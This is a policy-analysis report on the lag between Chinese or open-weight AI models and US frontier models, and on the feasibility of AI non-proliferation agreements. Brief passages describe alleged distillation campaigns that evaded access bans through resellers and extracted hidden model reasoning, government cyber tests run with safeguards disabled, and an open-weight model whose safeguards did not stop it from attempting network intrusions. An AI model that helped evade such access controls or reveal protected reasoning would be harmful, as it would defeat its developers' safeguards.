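# States catching up in frontier AI and the feasibility of non-proliferation agreements

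## What a non-proliferation agreement for AI would restrict, and whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba are some months behind. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call these two countries "producer states" and all the others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Together, the two producer states have roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI.

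Many governments want frontier AI, or at least secure access to it, for their economies and for defence against cyber attack. Many researchers fear its spread, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws also helps attackers find them, and some experts expect later systems that nobody can reliably control. These fears have led to proposals for a non-proliferation agreement, which would aim to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to states or groups that lack them. Governments have such an agreement for nuclear weapons, but the only existing restrictions on the spread of frontier AI are export controls that the United States and some of its allies run themselves.

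### What goes into a frontier model

To make a frontier model, a developer feeds a very large amount of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips adjust hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. "Compute" means the computing power the chips supply, and developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

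Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs by how easily a government can measure them and keep others from using them. With energy and the finished weights added, the comparison looks like this:

| | Counting it | Copying it | Withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Easy: units and performance are measurable | Impossible without advanced factories | Possible, since few firms make them |
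| Energy | Fairly easy at large sites | Impossible | Hard for a foreign state |
| Data | Hard | Almost free | Hard after publication |
| Methods | Hard | Almost free | Hard after publication |
| People | Easy to count heads, hard to judge skill | Impossible, though people teach and change jobs | Partly possible, through visas |
| Finished weights | Hard | Almost free | Possible until release or theft |

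Chips stand out among the things an agreement could restrict because so few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Large groups of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips draw around 10 megawatts.

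Methods are harder to restrict. Sastry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of governing algorithms with the United States' failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Developers can also find some new methods without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or roughly $250,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. However, many ideas that work in small experiments work less well at full scale, so developers still need a large cluster to learn which ones matter.

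Few people can do this work. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands worldwide, with a range from thousands (technical staff at the frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers). This scarcity may not last, because if AI systems take over most AI research, as the companies intend, the skill will be stored in a file that is as easy to copy as any other.

Almost every proposal starts with controls on chips. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that this replaces the hard question of which uses of AI are dangerous with the easier one of what a government can count. The paper is right that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than a frontier model, a point Sastry and colleagues partly concede. Chip controls can restrict general-purpose frontier models, but they would not cover every dangerous system.

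### The distance between leader and follower

The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable models, currently the United States. A follower, or catch-up state, such as China, is trying to reach capabilities the leader already has.

Two easily confused measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in June, the lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because much of the follower's speed comes from copying, which slows as less remains to copy. If the same follower had as much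 compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

These figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured them. The difference between the lag and the time needed to catch up still matters for any claim about how long a leader could safely wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is about the length of the lag, and the true catch-up time could be longer or shorter.

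Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and know-how from leaders to followers through publication, hiring, copying or theft. After OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, other groups built their own versions. The first to succeed had plenty of compute or large grants from someone who did, as Sastry and colleagues note, so knowing the method was not enough.

The debate repeatedly raises two ways that AI capabilities spread, open-weight release and distillation. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them once they are released. Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires only access to the stronger model. For example, a company might put a million questions to a rival's chatbot and train its own system on the answers.

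A country behind the leader can also supply AI models to others by releasing their weights. British and American government testers had the open-weight model Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An agreement that restricted only the leader's exports would not cover models released by other countries.

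### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals described as non-proliferation differ in who has to give something up. Some rely on suppliers denying access to others, some set the same limit for everyone, and some offer benefits to states that renounce the capability. Many combine these approaches.

Under supplier denial, the states that make advanced chips and models agree among themselves to keep them from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose parties would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that meet an international agency's safety rules. The agreement needs few parties because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The leading state can keep developing AI, but it gives up some sales and has to police smuggling and stop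 its partners from selling what it withholds. A state trying to catch up does not have to sign. It can accept the safety rules and buy chips, or it can stay outside and try to make its own, smuggle them, or do more with fewer.

Suppliers can also deny access to models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. Although this was one government's order rather than an agreement, it showed that denial can work within days but can also cut off users it was not aimed at. To deny models for long, the leader would also have to protect its weights from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore lists security requirements and limits on open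 release alongside export controls as non-proliferation measures.

Belfield expects critics to complain that his scheme rewards smuggling and efforts at self-sufficiency, unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, and antagonises China. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was small in scale and that self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away. On China, he points out that existing export controls already cut off its access to advanced chips, whereas his scheme would offer a way to loosen them if China gave verifiable assurances. He answers the charge of unfairness only with the general reply that critics must reckon with export controls that already exist and that he expects to continue.

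A common ceiling binds the leader as well, because all parties accept the same limit. This is usually a training threshold, a cap on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model; Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24. Under a moratorium, the stricter version, all parties stop advancing a capability for a time. *Summary* (2026), an outline of the same proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, compares the proposal to nuclear non-proliferation. The comparison is loose, because the nuclear treaty lets some states keep the weapons they have, whereas MIRI's proposal would bar every state from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains and that nobody has yet.

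A ceiling disadvantages the leader most, at least at first. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their own plan. If the limit is above the follower's present models, the follower can advance to it and roughly catch up, but if everyone stops where they are, the follower agrees to stay behind. Other states have to join too, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next developer would overtake them within a couple of years.

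In a renunciation bargain, some states keep a capability and others give it up in exchange for something. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, works this way. It has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The closest counterpart for AI is the plan in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), under which members regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and jointly deny chips to non-members. The leader keeps its position in return for sharing those benefits, while the follower gives up an independent frontier programme and has to depend on the leader.

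What the leader would offer in return is less settled. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to models, and sharing profits. O'Keefe warns that under the most generous offers, a state could take chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Providing access through the leader's own data centres avoids that danger, because the leader can cut it off. But the follower then has to fear being cut off, and since June 2026 it has had an example to point to. A bargain has to protect each side if the other changes its mind, but the benefits that best protect one side tend to leave the other exposed.

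### Four questions inside "feasible"

Calling such an agreement feasible may mean that states would sign it, that they would comply with it, that someone would detect cheating, or that it would stay effective as the technology advances.

Whether a government signs depends on what it expects to gain. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their plan does not exist today. In Gan's model, a state joins only if it values mutual restraint more than its share of the monitoring cost. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments' assessment of AI to change faster than in most fields of policy, leading them to prefer agreements with a plausible exit.

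A state can sign an agreement sincerely and still have reason to cheat. In Gan's model, each government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but would do even better by advancing in secret while the other waits. Finke assumes that no party could switch off another's chips, and concludes that the main reason to comply would then be the damage that cheating does to a state's reputation. That is a weak deterrent for a government that believes winning the race would give it a decisive advantage.

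Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, has to be quick as well as accurate. A breakout is a party's secret or open resumption of forbidden development. The other parties must detect it and respond before they lose their position, and the time they have to do so is the response window. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to monitor declared data centres and track new chips. They are less hopeful about finding chips that are already hidden, which gets harder as the compute needed for a violation falls.

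The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, so an agreement that works in its first year may not work in its fifth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts past gains in algorithmic efficiency at two to six times a year. If that pace continued for three years under a fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted training run would achieve what now takes 8 to 216 times as much compute. The upper figure is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold that Belfield described in 2024 as larger than any training run yet carried out. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Research bans would slow the gains, and Scher guesses that effort on frontier research might drop to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. It also assumes that states outside the agreement, or members secretly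 violating it, do not replace the lost research.

A proposal can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Supplier denial does not require the follower's agreement, but it lasts only as long as the follower cannot make its own chips or manage with fewer. A common ceiling would also restrain the leader, which makes it harder to get signed. No single kind of evidence settles all four questions, so the following sections cover each kind in turn: measurements of the lag, the record of national programmes, forecasts, formal models, earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies, draft treaties, technical studies of detection, and what governments and companies have agreed so far.

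## Measurements of how far the followers trail

To measure the lag, researchers give the same tests to many models and combine each model's results into a single score. They then take the follower's best score and look up when the leader first scored as high. In late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests, models and dates.

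### Chinese models against American ones

The longest record comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. In a 2026 comparison for the group, Luke Emberson took the best Chinese score as of each day and counted how long ago the leading American model was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

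For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3. American models had been above that level since 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. On 1 December 2025, a country whose best model was Qwen3-Max would therefore have been seven and a half months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and the top of that range is above the score of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released only in November, so a lag estimated from a single model could easily be wrong by several months.

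A three-year average is more robust, but it does not measure the current gap. The fourteen-month gap in spring 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, raises the average.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so Epoch AI finds much the same gap between open and closed models as between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent comparison of this kind. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

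On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The highest-scoring model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so a figure taken just after a release makes the follower look closer than it usually is. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 because four weeks passed without a better open model. Raschka's figures for release days alone do not show a steady narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi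 K3 95 days in 2026.

### Cybersecurity

The gap looks somewhat wider in hacking, the capability governments have acted on first. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared open and closed models on a version of the index that uses only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had reached 171 by mid-October. Lee and Barry counted back from mid-October to the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and put the lag at six to seven months.

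Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Part of the lag is waiting time, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 in mid-August, when the same American models were only four to five months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap by comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In the main simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

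AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. Still, a complete attack is closer to what governments fear than a short exercise is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

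The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack on a known software flaw. The test uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

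Kimi K3 also trailed in the simulated network that it broke into once in ten attempts. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. With safeguards on, those models would give an ordinary customer less help with an attack than the scores suggest, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. For someone planning an attack, the practical gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller than the measured one.

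Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen.

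### Why the estimates differ

Followers are closer on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months on the general index in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Results differ even within cybersecurity. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was behind both at building exploits. A project from the research programme SPAR compared three ways of measuring the US–China gap and found that the largest result was nearly five times the smallest (SPAR, 2026).

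Two indices from the same company can also give different rankings. Willison, a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. On the company's Progress Index, which Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only level with Fable 5.1.

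When scores are equal, the measured lag depends on the counting rule. Raschka measures the lag from when the leader first reaches the follower's score, and Emberson measures it from when the leader passes that score. Suppose a Chinese model matches the score of an American one that came out three months ago and is still the best in the world. Raschka's rule gives a lag of three months, and Emberson's gives zero.

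Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, so that its scores overstate how well it performs in ordinary use. Moonshot's published results show Kimi K3 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). British and American testers found a much wider gap a week later. The difference does not prove tuning, because the two sets of tests measure different skills and a developer may simply pick tests that suit its model.

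SPAR's project found that developers report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, this does not make the gap look smaller. AISI's December result is also hard to attribute to tuning, because Moonshot could hardly have trained its model for networks that AISI had only just introduced.

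Old tests can hide a gap too. The research firm SemiAnalysis recalls that in mid-2023, simple multiple-choice questions were enough to rank the best models. Once every good model answers nearly all of them correctly, the scores bunch together, however far apart the models are on harder work. If the same tests were used for years, followers would appear to catch up even if the gap on harder work had not narrowed.

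These figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. If the announced version was as good as the released one, Qwen3-Max was more than eleven months behind on 1 December 2025, not seven and a half. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the private gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. But if the leader began to keep its best models secret, the measured lag would shrink even though its actual lead had not.

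### Compute, spending and falling prices

Followers are much further behind in resources than in test scores. The United States and China control most frontier compute, but their shares are far from equal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, developed GLM-5.3, which came within six to seven months of the frontier in cybersecurity after a year in which the company spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. Distillation and hiring may partly explain how it came so close.

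The leaders' spending is also growing fast. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a fourfold yearly increase in Anthropic's compute spending, while total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. To keep its budget at even a tenth of the leader's, a follower has to increase its spending at the same rate as the leader.

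On the other hand, matching an old model takes less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on the general index in March 2023, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025 and scored 145. Following a few months behind also takes far less compute than leading. GPT-5, which reached 150 three months before Kimi K2 Thinking was released, may have taken sixteen times as much compute to train, though Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

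The price of using a given capability falls faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about thirteenfold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than eighteen months. AISI saw a similar drop in its July tests when it compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

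Suppose a government wants to use the best model of December 2026 to search all its software for flaws. The job would cost $100 million, but the government can spend only $10 million. If the price falls thirteenfold a year, the job will cost about $28 million after six months, less than $10 million after eleven months, and $7.7 million after a year.

The best score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 169 in October 2026, about sixteen points a year. At that pace, the model the government can afford in December 2027 will be about sixteen points below the new best, and developers will be spending two to three and a half times as much to train the next one. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as translating documents, the delay sets the government back only a year. In cyber defence, it may remain at a disadvantage, because an attacker with the newest model may find flaws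 that a year-old model misses.

Falling prices therefore give followers almost any fixed capability within a few years, but do not make them equal to the leader. This trend partly helps an agreement to keep followers behind the leader, but makes it harder for an agreement to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. That difficulty is not limited to states. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

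### If the leader stopped

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, though its figures show why this lag is a poor guide to catch-up time. It uses data from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

The length of tasks that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Open models' lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months. If closed models stopped improving and open models kept up their pace, open models would catch up in 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months.

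But the developers of open models set that pace while closed models were still improving. If most of their speed came from copying, as in Gan's scenario, they might need much longer than 4.4 months. If they worked mostly on their own, 3.1 months could be about right. The measured lag would be the same in both cases.

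## How China pursues frontier AI under restrictions

Chinese companies copy some methods from American companies and develop others themselves. They also have to find chips, because the United States restricts exports of the best ones. Published papers and court cases document some of this, but much of the other information comes from American competitors, intelligence agencies and anonymous sources in news reports.

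### Chips made in China

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. According to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), about 40 per cent of the Ascend chips Huawei produced in early 2025 worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories lack them. Their older machines have to print the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes time and adds errors. The factories are also short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, a fast chip spends much of its time waiting. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer makes this memory in volume yet. Huawei sells chips with memory under its own brand but has not named the manufacturer.

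Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans. The analysis puts Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's grew faster. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose figures that show the controls working. Factories also do not always produce what companies plan. But even if Huawei produced five times as much in 2026 as the analysis suggests, its output would be a fifth of Nvidia's.

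Chinese chips are nevertheless taking over the Chinese market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to dominate the market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast a 90 per cent share for Chinese chips. Chinese firms could hold that share even during a severe shortage, because if Nvidia can sell very little in China, the total supply may be far smaller than customers want.

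### Foreign chips

Chinese companies also use American chips, which they buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. To stay within the export limits, Nvidia designed weaker versions of its chips for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of getting restricted chips was "huge, really huge".

Smuggling may be a bigger problem than Belfield thought in 2024. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At about $250,000 for eight H100 chips, those servers would contain roughly 80,000 chips. That is 0.4 per cent of the 20.2 million chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but it would be enough for one company to train a very large model. The charges are unproven, and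 a single case cannot show how many chips smugglers have moved in total.

Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and their engineers in China can use them over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in Southeast Asia. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend it to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

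The Commerce Department then closed the gap by regulation. Its export control bureau, BIS, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster explains its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is based in China or whose ultimate parent is based there. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

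Because the rule covers parent companies, a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. An independent middleman is harder to catch, because officials have to find out who is actually using the chips. *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people familiar with the company cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still brought Moonshot to within two months of the frontier, its lag just before the next release would rise from eight months to fourteen.

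This estimate assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve, and a company hoping for licences has a reason to stress the damage. Still, there are early signs that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November.

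### Doing more with less compute

With so few chips, Chinese developers have a strong reason to save compute. They commonly divide a model into many parts and use only a few of them for each word, so the model can be very large without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run it. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (weights). Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, and outsiders can test how well the model performs.

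Claims about cost are harder to check. DeepSeek became famous for reporting that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million. The company noted in its technical report that this figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. American intelligence agencies say it also leaves out the cost of data taken from American models, but they have not published a full estimate. In March 2025, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had trained models on domestic chips at lower cost and with results similar to those from American chips. Recorded Future repeats this claim.

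Anthropic argues that efficiency cannot make up for missing compute, because developers need compute to find better methods. But many innovations need very little hardware, as Scher reported, so the shortage will mainly make it harder for Chinese companies to test new methods at full scale.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger "teacher" model, a developer collects its answers, discards the bad ones (for example, by running the code to see whether it works), and trains its own "student" model on the rest. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

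*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to train smaller Qwen models. The researchers' own papers confirm that the practice exists, but they do not show how the companies train their flagship models.

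In a joint US advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

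American developers bar users in China, so the companies allegedly used "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and got models to write out reasoning that the American developers try to keep hidden. This reasoning is especially useful for training because a student model can learn the method as well as the answer. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

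American companies had made similar accusations in February. Just Security gives figures of 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. A company can count suspicious requests in its own records better than outsiders can, but it cannot see what the other side did with the answers. The agencies may know more from unpublished intelligence, which the public cannot check.

The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also believe that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a cautious claim about what the government knew, and that the agencies do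 not claim it directed the campaigns.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. American officials had raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials there defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

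They are right that distillation is standard. Developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and it is not illegal. Americans complain that Chinese companies used false accounts to distil a competitor's models, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. Anthropic wants Congress to make such campaigns clearly illegal. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) shows that Americans have also built products on Chinese open-weight models, though the Chinese developers had offered those models for anyone to use.

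It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The US official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and probably had an interest in the answer, so their statements cannot settle the question.

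The agencies' figures suggest that distillation helped mainly in the last stages of training. Developers train a large model on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens could not have supplied most of its general knowledge. Much smaller amounts are enough in the last stages, when the model learns to reason, write code and carry out long tasks. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to train one from the beginning.

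American companies are now blocking distillation more effectively, which could show how much Chinese developers depend on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that models built through distillation might not hold up over time. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

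But the new chip rule took effect in the same month. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two restrictions as a joint threat to Chinese developers, and if more models are delayed in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible. The evidence so far suggests that distillation has been a valuable shortcut in the last stages of training, but Chinese companies do much of the other work themselves. If the leader stopped advancing, these companies would probably slow down as they had less left to copy, but they would keep making progress.

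### Money, energy and people

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Recorded Future estimates that government guidance funds, which combine public and private money, invest about $16 billion a year in companies that probably work on AI. A separate state fund for the chip industry held stakes in at least 74 companies by early 2023. Recorded Future expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $320 billion in 2025. These figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that Chinese state money clearly does not match American private investment.

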